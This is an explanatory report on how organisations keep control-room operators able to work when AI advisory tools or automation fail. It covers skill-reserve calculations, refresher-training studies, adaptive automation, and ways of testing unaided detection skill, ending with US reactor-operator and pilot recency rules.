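Many organisations plan to retrain people if a tool fails for good. Gan and Gan point out that retraining can't help with decisions made before it takes effect, and they work out how much skill an organisation must already have to cover that period.

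Let K* be the skill needed to meet a chosen standard without the tool. A fraction q of existing skill survives each period, and training that begins when the outage starts first helps L periods later. An organisation that starts with skill K then has:

- K at the start of the outage
- qK after one period
- q²K after two periods
- q^(L−1) × K in the last period before the new training helps

Skill is lowest in that last period. If it is high enough then, it was high enough throughout, so the requirement is q^(L−1) × K ≥ K*. Dividing both sides by q^(L−1) gives the reserve rule:

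K ≥ K*/q^(L−1)

Suppose 90% of skill survives each period and new training takes four periods to help, so q = 0.9 and L = 4. Then q³ is 0.729, and the organisation needs to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372, times the required skill. It then has about 1.235 times the requirement after one period, about 1.111 times after two, and exactly enough after three. An organisation that starts with exactly the required skill falls short after one period and has about 73% of the requirement after three.

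An organisation needs a smaller reserve of skill if training is already under way. If a course due to finish in the next period will add 0.2 of the required skill, the organisation can start with about 1.15 times the requirement. The reserve can also be smaller if the outage ends sooner, or if working without the tool keeps people in practice, as it probably did in Ukraine during almost a year without automation.

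Skill doesn't fade in an outage of a few hours, so the rule only requires operators to be good enough at the start. The rule is more useful when a company loses a tool for years, as the Finnish accountants did, because departures also reduce q. Suppose a control room needs ten people who can work without a tool, its trained operators leave at 8% a year, and a replacement takes four years to become competent. It would need 10/0.92³, or about 13, people with that skill on the day it lost the tool. It could manage with fewer if it already had suitable people in training.

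### Long, rare outages and short, frequent ones

An owner cannot decide how much skill to keep from an availability figure alone, because the same average can come from short, frequent outages or long, rare ones. In the model, the checker is down 20% of the time on average. If each period's outcome is independent of the last, outages last just over one period on average, with about five working periods between them. In the main simulation, outages tend to persist, lasting about eight periods on average, with about 33 working periods between them.

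Gan and Gan calculated how much harm a first unit of skill would prevent under each outage pattern, using the intermediate checker. When outages are independent, the figure is 2.46 whether or not the checker is working today. When outages persist, it is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed.

Long, rare outages therefore weaken the incentive to prepare and strengthen the incentive to train after a failure begins. Waiting makes sense if the training is useful before the outage ends, but it leaves the organisation least ready at the start.

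In real workplaces, frequent outages also give people practice, so two tools with the same total downtime could have very different effects on operators' manual skills. A tool that fails for an hour every week would annoy operators but keep them ready, while one that fails for two days a year might leave them badly out of practice when it does.

### The lowest average cost or a guaranteed minimum

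The same simulation provides the strongest support for relying on the tool. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but its advantage the rest of the time more than makes up for this.

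That comparison holds only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. The simulated figures imply that the weaker checker would perform better if more than about 40% of all errors fell within the 20% of periods when the checker is down. Errors would have to be nearly three times as frequent during outages as at other times. This could happen in a control room, since a storm or a cyber attack can disable a tool and damage the grid at the same time.

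An organisation can instead set a minimum, such as detecting at least half of all errors in any outage, however rare. Minimising average cost does not guarantee this, because a rare outage has little effect on the average. With a minimum, the organisation also does not need to estimate how often outages will happen, which is hard when it has seen one or none.

| Checker | Lowest cost per period | Extra cost of detecting at least 50% in any outage |
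|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

Gan and Gan's costs are in arbitrary units and include both training and the harm from missed errors. The minimum adds about 15% to the cost of using the best checker, but the total of 0.807 is still far below the cost of using either of the others. In this simulation, then, the case against a human fallback supports installing the better tool, but the organisation should spend part of the saving on keeping people able to work without it.

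The result could be different where practice is very expensive or the minimum is very high, because at some point a second system becomes better value. For example, detecting 90% of errors without the checker would require a K of 8.31, more than three times that of the organisation with the intermediate checker.

### Accepting more false alarms

During an outage, people can make up for some lost skill by being more cautious. If they raise an alarm on weaker evidence, they catch more errors but also stop to investigate more false alarms.

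Raising the false-alarm rate to 20% changes the 1.645 in the formula to 0.842. For the organisation with the most informative checker, detection at the start of an outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra training. The skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26.

A grid operator who has lost an AI advisory tool might similarly postpone planned maintenance or keep more spare generating capacity running than seems necessary. The utilities that said they would keep restored parts of the grid separate for longer if they had no automatic monitoring described a similar precaution. Each precaution costs money, but it gives an out-of-practice operator more room for error.

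Caution also takes up staff time. In the earlier example of a grid run by telephone, the control room received 160 readings an hour. If nearly all of them are normal, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 8 needless investigations an hour, and a 20% rate means about 32. A crew with nobody to spare could miss a real fault while investigating false alarms. An owner who plans to rely on caution should therefore plan for more staff.

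### When skill matters only after the AI fails

Gan and Gan assume that people contribute while the tool is working. Singh and colleagues study a different arrangement, in which the AI does the job better than the worker, so involving the worker lowers output. For an employer whose workers cannot easily leave, skill then pays only when the AI fails. If the employer otherwise leaves the work to the AI:

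expected output = (1 − π) × α + π × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI fails 5% of the time (π = 0.05) and gets 90% of tasks right when it works (α = 0.9), while the worker gets 60% right alone (s = 0.6). Training that raises the worker to 70% adds half a percentage point to expected output. If a new AI gets 99% right but fails just as often, the training still adds half a point. If the AI fails 1% of the time, the training adds a tenth of a point.

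An employer in this position therefore invests less in skill if it expects the AI to become more reliable, but not if it expects the AI only to become more capable. It aims to keep workers just skilled enough to take over when the AI fails, and it gives the least skilled workers the most practice because they gain the most from it.

Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, as Bainbridge argued. Singh and colleagues work out the share of the work that has to go through a person to stop their skill from declining:

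share needed = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

In this formula, γ is how fast skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. In one example with illustrative values (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time needs to be involved in 57% of the work. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the worker needs to be involved in 92%, which would defeat the purpose of having the AI. These percentages should not be applied to a real plant, but they suggest why practice with a very reliable tool probably has to happen away from live work.

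When workers can change employers, an employer's incentives to train them are less clear. The employer may gain less from training people who then leave, but it may also attract good staff by offering work that builds skill. Singh and colleagues find that this can shift practice towards the more skilled workers. US reactor operators' licences are valid at only one plant, so their situation is probably closer to that of workers who can't change employers.

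Nobody has fitted either model to control-room data, but they seem to suit different tools. Singh and colleagues' model is the better fit for an automatic controller that holds a temperature steady, because the operator gives it little help. The case for practising manual control then depends mainly on how often the controller fails and how bad the consequences are. With an AI advisory tool such as California's Genie, the operator still reads and judges the situation, as in Gan and Gan's model. Each improvement in the tool's summaries gives operators less reason to read the original reports, even if the tool fails just as often. A utility should therefore reconsider how much practice its operators get whenever such a tool's summaries improve, as well as when its reliability changes.

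## Which training keeps manual skills usable?

Refresher training is any practice, testing or rehearsal after initial training that aims to keep a skill usable. A utility that pays for it could have operators start up a plant on a simulator, take a test, or study the procedure at a desk. Most employers choose the format by common sense, but researchers in Germany have compared several formats on a simulated process plant.

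### Three refreshers for a plant start-up

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments at Ruhr University Bochum, each with 80 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that turns waste water into fresh water and gas. Real crews seldom start up a plant, but when they do, they must take the steps in the right order and at the right time. For example, the operator of the simulated plant opens one valve, waits until a tank holds more than 200 litres, and then opens the next. The students had three or four minutes to complete at least 13 steps, while also recording the level of another tank every 50 seconds.

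In the first experiment, the steps always came in the same order. In the second, the last few steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, students had to carry out a short second sequence alongside the main one when a certain tank became too full or too empty.

Everyone trained for two hours in the first week. A week later, three groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour. The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third group did symbolic rehearsal, going over the task without performing it. They put the steps in order, looked for errors in a written procedure, and labelled valves on a picture of the screen. The fourth group had no refresher.

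After another week, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows the average number of mistakes on the first attempt, calculated from Frank and Kluge's published percentages.

| Start-up task | Possible mistakes | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 15 | 3.9 (26%) | 5.9 (39%) | 6.3 (42%) | 8.0 (53%) |
| Steps depend on a temperature | 19 | 6.7 (35%) | 11.4 (60%) | 11.4 (60%) | 12.7 (67%) |
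| Two sequences at once | 21 | 7.4 (35%) | 10.1 (48%) | 9.0 (43%) | 13.4 (64%) |

Across the three experiments combined, people who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none. Practice was significantly better than the skill test, which was no better than symbolic rehearsal. Skill was hardest to maintain on the second task, which on its own showed no significant difference in mistakes between the refreshed groups and the group without a refresher.

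The mistakes greatly reduced the plant's output. In the third experiment, the output of students without a refresher fell from 490 litres of gas at the end of training to 44 litres two weeks later, while the practice group's fell from 435 litres to 294. These drops overstate the forgetting, because the first figure is each student's best of four attempts and the second is a single attempt. This affects all the groups equally, so the difference between them is more reliable.

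Symbolic rehearsal failed almost completely on the task that depended on a temperature. Students who had rehearsed at a desk produced less than one litre on average, compared with 19 litres for those who had done nothing, 106 for the practice group and 160 for the skill-test group. This is a worrying result for control rooms that rely on reading through procedures once a year.

### Why testing did not win

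Research on learning from texts has often found that people remember material better if they recall it than if they study it again. This testing effect would have favoured the skill test, but Frank and Kluge did not find it. One explanation they discuss is that the effect is weaker for tasks that keep changing while a person performs them.

A simpler explanation is that the practice group started the plant four times and the skill-test group only once. The practice group could also correct its errors from the manual. The experiments therefore don't show whether four attempts from memory, each followed by feedback, would work better than four with the manual open.

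Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they report that both refreshers took about half an hour. Each student taking the skill test also had their own experimenter, while the practice group worked in fours. An employer might find that practice works better and also takes less of instructors' time.

The type of test also matters. In two earlier experiments with 68 people each, the same researchers found that desk exercises and written tests preserved knowledge of a start-up procedure, but skill at carrying it out still declined moderately. Frank and Kluge say that testing a skill by having people perform the procedure is more effective than testing their knowledge alone.

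All of these participants were beginners, and the breaks lasted only weeks. The results are good evidence that hands-on practice works better than the alternatives for a new skill, but they don't show how long the benefit lasts in experienced operators.

### Refreshers under stress

Operators who restart a plant after a failure often have managers standing behind them, impatient to resume production. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested whether a refresher still helps under this pressure. They trained engineering students on the fixed-order start-up and analysed the results of 76. A week later, about half of these students practised it four times.

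In the third week, some students had to sit a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 while two people in white coats watched coldly and a camera recorded the students. These students' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose sharply. The other students did similar exercises without an audience. Everyone then started up the plant.

| Group | Gas produced on first attempt (litres) | Tank readings recorded, out of 3 |
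|---|---|---|
| Refresher, stress | 276 | 2.42 |
| Refresher, no stress | 257 | 3.00 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 | 1.55 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 | 2.05 |

The refresher roughly doubled output. Stress did not reduce output, but stressed students recorded fewer tank readings, even after the refresher. If operators react the same way, a crew under pressure may keep the main job going but stop checking everything else and lose situation awareness. Refreshers should probably include a second task that competes for attention, as this one did.

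The refresher's advantage in output was gone by the third attempt, so two attempts of at most three minutes each made up for missing it. On a real plant, however, those first two attempts could damage equipment. The stressful part of the experiment ended before the start-up began, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of a manager who asks questions throughout the start-up.

### Known procedures and new faults

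A start-up is the same task each time, but during a tool outage operators may face a fault they have never practised. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues tested people on both practised and unpractised faults. Forty students from technical courses in Switzerland trained for about three hours on a simulated spacecraft life-support system like the one in the Hull experiment. They learned to handle five faults, and had to keep the cabin air within limits while they looked for the cause.

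One group learned by drill, following the written steps five times for each fault. A second had emphasis-shift training, in which the whole simulation runs but the trainee concentrates on stabilising the air in one exercise and on finding the fault in the next. This is meant to teach people to divide their attention without having to master everything at once. A third group had the same training plus questions about situation awareness. The instructor froze the simulation and asked about the state of a reading, what it meant, and what the trainee should do next.

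The table gives the share of faults that each group diagnosed wrongly.

| Training | Type of fault | Straight after training | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Practised | 21.5% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Drill | New | 46.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Emphasis shift | Practised | 40.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Emphasis shift | New | 38.5% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Emphasis shift with questions | Practised | 50.0% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
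| Emphasis shift with questions | New | 53.6% | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Within each column, people trained by drill made the fewest errors on practised faults. Drill helped little with new faults, and people who had drilled still got nearly half of them wrong after six weeks. Each test used a different selection of faults, so comparing the columns does not show how quickly people forgot.

The evidence for the other two methods is thin. Burkolter and colleagues conclude that emphasis shift with questions helped people diagnose new faults. After six weeks, this group's error rate was 10.5 points lower than the drill group's, but the test contained only three new faults, so the gap is about one extra correct diagnosis per three people. Straight after training, this group had done worse than the drill group. Emphasis shift on its own showed no clear advantage, and adding questions did not improve situation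 awareness scores.

The researchers suspected that beginners could not follow set steps and reason about the whole system at the same time. They suggested drilling the steps first and teaching whole-system reasoning later. That order seems sensible, but they did not test it.

### Who benefits from which refresher

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 studies and other documents from 1972 to 2019. It distinguishes temporal transfer (using a skill again after a long break) from adaptive transfer (applying it to a new situation). In the review, repeated drill improved temporal transfer but not adaptive transfer. Teaching people how the parts of a system affect one another improved both. This agrees with the Hull experiment.

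The most suitable method depends on a person's experience and memory. Beginners gain more from practising the steps, and a lesson on how everything interacts may overwhelm them. Experienced operators already know many of the steps, so they gain more from exercises that make them explain or predict what the system will do. People who were good at memorising gained the most from symbolic rehearsal, and Klostermann and colleagues recommend hands-on practice for those who are not.

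In one study, watching a video of good and bad performance helped people deal with a new situation but did not slow the loss of the skill they had practised. In another, operators who had refresher practice still declined most in the skill that was simplest and most familiar to them, and nobody could explain why.

The review concludes that even a minor refresher is better than none. It does not estimate the size of the benefit, because its tables record only whether each method improved performance. The studies also defined "complex task" very differently, and only 28% of the documents dealt with process industries. The review is therefore more useful for choosing a type of refresher than for deciding how often to hold one.

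### Simulators

A simulator lets operators practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on purpose. Klostermann and colleagues found that, for retaining complex skills, making people think as they would on the job matters more than physical resemblance, so the simulator does not have to look exactly like the control room.

A simulator for process control has to reproduce the plant's timing. Kluge (2016) notes that operators have to picture how fast linked variables are changing and develop a feel for when to act. They could learn this on an ordinary desktop computer if the simulated vessel warms up at the same rate as the real one. They would learn the wrong adjustments from an expensive replica with the wrong delay. The simulation also needs updating as the plant ages and its valves begin to stick.

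Tests with industrial staff are rare. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tried a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee chemical technicians. After the refresher, the trainees made fewer errors in simulated emergencies and responded faster. The test is closer to control-room work than experiments with students are, but the group was small and had little experience to lose.

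Virtual reality training may also seem more useful than it is. In *Benefits and impact of emergency training in a VR environment*, participants liked being able to make mistakes safely and believed the training would help them stay calm, though some doubted it could reproduce the stress of a real emergency. Participants in active and more passive roles had equally favourable opinions of the training, which suggests that trainees' satisfaction is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

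Crews also need to practise together. According to Klostermann and colleagues, teams lose the ability to coordinate over time, and declines in individual skill do not fully explain this. In one experiment they describe, the teams that performed best after a break had trained with deliberate disruptions to their usual ways of coordinating. The review found no studies of team refreshers for complex tasks. A second trial in *What should I do now?* has since begun to address this gap. After three sessions of a team game at work, its 45 participants showed more of the teamwork that the game was meant to encourage. The trial compared people before and after the sessions, so they may have improved partly because they knew what the researchers were looking for.

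Trainees' wages are a small part of the cost of refresher training. At about $50 an hour, the median pay of a US power plant operator, four half-hour refreshers a year cost roughly $100 per operator. Building the simulator, paying instructors and covering the operator's shift would cost far more, and a small plant would spread that expense over few operators.

### Scheduled work without the tool

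Operators could instead practise on the real process by switching the tool off at planned times. This needs no simulator, and it shows them how the plant behaves today. Nobody seems to have tested it in a control room. The best support is a correlation between the airline pilots' recent practice and how accurately they flew.

The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still worked regularly without AI. If the software caused that fall, regularly working without a tool does not guarantee that people will work well without it.

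Switching off automatic controllers for practice can also be dangerous. Kluge and colleagues cite a warning that the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board issued in 2017, after Hurricane Harvey had forced plants to shut down. The board said that restarting is hazardous because many things happen at once and people run many automatic systems by hand. A plant should not go through a restart just to give its crew practice. But when it has to start up anyway, a less experienced operator could take the controls with a veteran alongside. The plant is already taking most of the risk, and the veteran, who would otherwise get the practice, needs it least.

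An AI advisory tool is easier to practice without because removing it doesn't change the process itself. It could also keep running out of the crew's sight. In California, for example, operators could read the equipment reports themselves for an hour while a supervisor looked at Genie's summary. If the crew missed a dangerous combination of outages, the supervisor would point it out before anyone acted. The crew would get realistic practice at little risk as long as the supervisor paid attention, but they would work more slowly, and the utility would need a second qualified person for that hour.

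### Automation that hands control back

Designers can build manual practice into the automation. With adaptive automation, the system gives a task back to the operator from time to time, either on a schedule or when something triggers the handover.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a temporary return to manual control in a flight simulation. Participants kept an aircraft on target and managed its fuel while automation handled the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed, which they did poorly for the first 40 minutes. In one group, everyone then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes, while in another only those who had been monitoring badly did so. After the automation took over again, both groups detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed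 automated.

Ten minutes of manual work therefore improved monitoring for the rest of the session. The experiment did not measure whether manual skills lasted longer as a result. A short period of manual control could keep an operator alert on a night shift without giving them any practice at handling the faults that matter most.

Later research has not filled that gap. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest benefit for safety measures such as noticing critical events (an effect size of 0.30). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Of the two that tested manual performance afterwards, one found no difference from ordinary automation and the other found a slight decline.

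If an operator does not notice that a handover has returned control to them, nobody may be controlling the process. Johnson found the weakest results when the system switched control in response to the operator's performance, and some people felt reprimanded by these switches. On a live plant, the system should announce each handover clearly, let the operator refuse it, and never make one during an upset.

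*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes a newer design in which AI assistance selects what the person practises in tasks such as driving a racing car. A student driver may take a corner well from the ideal line but struggle to recover after drifting wide, so the assistance guides the driver into situations that offer more to learn, while keeping overall performance high. The equivalent on a plant would be to let a temperature drift slightly so that the operator could correct it. That would make a good simulator exercise, but few owners would allow it on a live process.

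### Asking for the operator's judgement first

An AI advisory tool could require operators to enter their own answer before it shows its answer. For example, a fault-finding tool could indicate that it has found a likely cause for an alarm, but not show it until the operator enters one. The operator would then compare the two. This gives operators practice in diagnosis many times a week on the real plant.

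The evidence is indirect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solving logic puzzles could ask a simulated AI assistant for help. How well they later performed without the assistant depended less on how often they had asked for help than on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves. The paper recommends designs that encourage a first attempt or give partial hints, as the mathematics tutor in Turkey did. But it did not compare such a design with an ordinary one, and the people who kept reasoning may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

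In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested design changes in a randomised experiment with 704 people. Participants practised fractions with a chatbot that explained the approach and gave the full answer only on request, then took a test without it. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used at most general guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full solution.

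The points made no detectable difference. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). For example, with the feedback, people who would have asked for the answer half the time would ask about 32% of the time, and people who would have got half of the test right would get about 60%.

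A utility could easily copy this by showing operators, perhaps once a month, how often they accepted the tool's diagnosis without opening the underlying readings. It is unknown whether this would work on experienced staff, who are there to run a plant and may not care about learning the way someone practising fractions does.

Operators probably cannot judge how much practice they need. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people on a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, and those without averaged 21.5. The advantage did not reliably last once the help was gone, yet the people who had used AI rated their unaided performance higher than the others rated theirs. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). A training schedule should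 therefore not depend on operators asking for a refresher when they feel rusty.

The main drawback of asking operators for their own answer first is the time it takes. If a tool makes 20 recommendations in a shift and each question takes two minutes, the operator loses 40 minutes. Asking about a random one in five would take eight. Asking adds little risk to the process because the operator sees the tool's answer before acting, but the question must disappear when an alarm needs a quick response. Busy operators may also enter the first thing that comes to mind, which gives them no practice.

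### A sample year for one task

Suppose a power station has a water-treatment unit with an automatic start-up sequence and an AI tool that diagnoses faults. The owner wants operators to be able to start the unit by hand when neither is working. A training programme based on this research might look like this.

| How often | What the operator does | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months, 45 minutes | Starts the simulated unit once from memory, then four times with the procedure, recording tank levels throughout | Four practice runs, on students one week later | The attempt from memory, the three-month gap, the benefit for experienced staff |
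| Every 3 months, 45 minutes | Diagnoses two familiar faults and one new one on the simulator, then explains how each affected the rest of the unit | Drill for familiar faults, on students for up to six weeks | The mix of faults; the evidence on new faults is weak |
| Twice a year, 2 hours | Restores the unit with the whole crew while the instructor cuts off a phone line | Disrupted team training, in a different task | This exercise and its timing |
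| Once a month, 1 hour | Works without seeing the AI tool while a supervisor watches its advice | Nothing directly | All of it |
| Every shift, a few minutes | Enters a diagnosis for some alarms before seeing the tool's | Feedback on AI use, with fractions | The benefit of answering first, and any benefit for operators |
| Whenever the real unit has to start | Takes a turn at the controls beside an experienced colleague | Nothing directly | All of it |

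The simulator sessions and crew exercises take ten hours a year, or about 0.5% of a full-time job. At median pay, that is roughly $500 in wages per operator, not counting instructors, replacement staff and the simulator. The remaining activities take place during normal work.

An owner with little money should start with the four practice runs, which have the best evidence. An operator who already starts the unit by hand every few weeks could skip most of them and practice handling new faults instead.

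The three-month gap between refreshers is a guess. Unless a regulator sets a minimum, the owner could find a better figure by randomly assigning half of the operators to refreshers every three months and half to every six, then comparing how well each group did on its first attempt from memory after a year. If they did equally well, the owner could move everyone to six months and use the savings for the crew exercises.

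## How can anyone tell whether operators could still take over?

An owner who pays for refresher training needs to know whether operators can do the work without the tool afterwards. Most employers record how well the job goes with the tool running, who attended which course, and how many qualified people are on the roster, but none of these records measures how well operators work without the tool.

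Good results with a tool may come mostly from the tool, so they don't show that operators could manage without it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation that caught the most errors while its checker worked caught the fewest when the checker failed. Attendance at training shows only that someone spent the time. In Frank and Kluge's first start-up experiment, students who rehearsed at a desk spent as long as those who practised, but afterwards made about 60% more mistakes.

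Headcount can be misleading because a takeover may depend on a few people with a particular skill. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where area chairs weigh reviewers' assessments and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12. Similarly, a control room could have enough dispatchers but only one who has ever restarted part of the grid.

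### Planting faults

The direct way to measure unaided performance is to remove the tool and give operators cases with known answers. Real faults are too rare in a well-run plant to supply enough cases. Gan and Gan suggest planting artificial faults, as software testers do when they put errors into a program to see whether their checks catch them.

For example, California's grid operator could test how well its staff manage without Genie, the assistant that summarises reports on out-of-service equipment. Engineers would take 200 sets of past reports describing outages they had confirmed were safe. In half of the sets, they would change a detail so that two pieces of equipment were out of service at once and a line could overload. Without Genie, operators who had never seen these reports would mark each set as safe or dangerous. They would then judge another 200 sets with Genie, and the engineers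 would compare the results.

The engineers would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because an operator who marked every set as dangerous would catch every fault without showing any skill.

A test like this measures only how well people detect the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Its cases should also resemble those that operators would face during a tool outage. If a tool fails because the grid has changed in ways its developers did not expect, the operators will probably have to judge unfamiliar cases, and a test on routine ones would make them look better prepared than they are.

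### Scoring the answers

Psychologists combine hits and false alarms in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that people mark as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they mark as faulty. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. 5% of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) is −1.645. People who guess have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

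In an example from Gan and Gan, staff without their checker catch 50% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

With the checker, they catch 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate:

d′ = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993

This score can reveal a decline that the detection rate does not. Suppose that a year later the same staff still catch half of the errors without the checker, but now raise false alarms on 20% of sound cases. Their d′ has fallen to 0.842, about half of what it was. They have become worse at telling good cases from bad ones, and still catch half of the errors only because they flag cases more readily.

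If the staff and the checker rely on independent evidence, their squared d′ values can be added. Squared d′ is 2.71 (1.645²) for the staff alone and 8.96 (2.993²) for the staff with the checker, so the checker adds 6.25.

Results with the tool on are a poor guide to how well staff would work without it, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the supplier improves the checker so that it adds 8 instead of 6.25, while the staff's own contribution falls from 2.71 to 0.96. The total is still 8.96, so a manager who looked only at the assisted results would still see 91.1% of errors caught. Without the checker, however, the staff would now catch about 25% instead of 50%.

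Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the tool by itself on the same cases. If people using the tool do worse than the two separate scores predict, they may be deferring to it when they should rely on their own judgement. The shortfall could also arise because the people and the tool detect the same things, or because the tool gives only a yes or no, which carries less information than a graded score. Retesting the tool on recent cases can also show the owner whether its own score has dropped, a sign that it may be failing silently, before operators have relied on it for months.

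### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan calculate that d′ in this example has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because a 5% false-alarm rate means only five false alarms in 100. If the staff had happened to raise three, their d′ would have been 1.88, and with eight it would have been 1.41.

The table shows how far unaided detection must fall between two tests before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, using a 95% margin and assuming false alarms stay at 5%. The first two standard errors come from Gan and Gan, and the other figures follow from the same approximation.

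| Faulty cases per test | Sound cases per test | Standard error of d′ | Detection would have to fall from 50% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.06 | 43% |

The smallest test is enough to show an owner whether staff meet a demanding standard. Catching 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.926, and staff who score around 1.645 are clearly well short of that. But small tests are poor at showing gradual deskilling. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a period without practice or training would cut detection from 50% to about 45%, a drop that even the largest test in the table could miss.

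Waiting longer between tests makes a decline easier to see. After four such periods, detection would have fallen to about 34%. An owner can also pool results across operators. Fifty operators who each judged 30 faulty and 30 sound cases would supply the 1,500 of each in the last row, although the test would need to be larger if they judged the same cases and tended to make the same mistakes. Pooled results show whether the workforce as a whole is getting worse, but they are little help in judging whether the person on shift could cope.

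Owners can also use repeated tests to estimate how much skill survives each period, which they need to know to work out how much to hold in reserve. Regression to the mean can distort this estimate, because the drop after a lucky first score can look like skill decay. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using the score on one half to correct for luck in the other.

None of this shows that the tool caused a decline. To test this, Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to teams in a random order and testing every team throughout. Every team eventually gets the tool, but for a while only some have it, so researchers can separate its effect from anything else that changed that year. A company with only one control room would need to run the study with other companies.

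### What a detection score leaves out

d′ ignores speed, so a crew that finds a fault in two minutes gets the same score as one that takes twenty. This omission is serious because the clearest sign of decline in the Hull life-support experiment was slower diagnosis, with no clear rise in wrong answers. A simple fix is to set a deadline based on how fast the process develops and count any later answer as a miss.

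The score also doesn't measure manual control. To test this skill, an instructor could ask an operator to make a step change on a simulator without a warm-up, and record the number of adjustments, the size of any overshoot, and the time the process took to settle.

Individual scores do not measure how well people work together either. Both Air France 447 co-pilots noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings, so each would have scored a hit on a detection test, but neither called for the procedure for that failure. Crews therefore need a joint exercise in which they have to agree on what is wrong and act on it.

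Finally, people who know that half of the cases are faulty will probably search harder than they would on a quiet night shift. Planting occasional faults in ordinary work would be more realistic, but a supervisor would have to reveal each one before anybody acted on it. This method would also be slow. If each of five crews met one planted fault a week, collecting 100 answers would take 20 weeks.

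### Reactor operators

The rules for US nuclear reactor operators come closest to such a test of any that apply to operators today. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (federal regulations as of July 2026) requires operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

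This minimum counts time in the job, which may involve very little manual control. If the reactor runs steadily for three months, an operator could meet the requirement by watching it for 56 hours.

The retraining rules are more demanding. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The operating test covers a sample of skills, including interpreting instruments, controlling the plant in abnormal and emergency conditions, and working as part of the control-room team.

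Operators also have to practise particular tasks. Each year they start up and shut down the reactor while controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand, and they make large power changes with the control rods on manual. They also practise for events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they deal with a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for any task they don't do at the plant, and senior operators get credit for directing others. The list can vary between plants because the NRC can approve a different programme based on an analysis of the job.

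The regulations also require owners to keep testing their simulators and correct any differences from the real plant, so operators should not be practising on an outdated model.

These rules don't require operators to take the annual test without AI. A simulator built for a particular plant has to model the systems operators use in the plant's control room. If the owner installed an AI advisory tool there, the simulator would presumably include it, and an operator could pass the test with the tool running. The owner could fix this at little cost by switching the tool off for part of the test.

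The rules may soon change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a slide deck from February, lists the regulations on operators' licences among those under revision. In September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation, partly to allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to the summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The summary does not make clear whether the quarterly shifts or the annual test would change.

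### Airline pilots

The US airline rule is much simpler. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, who often get few chances to land the real aircraft.

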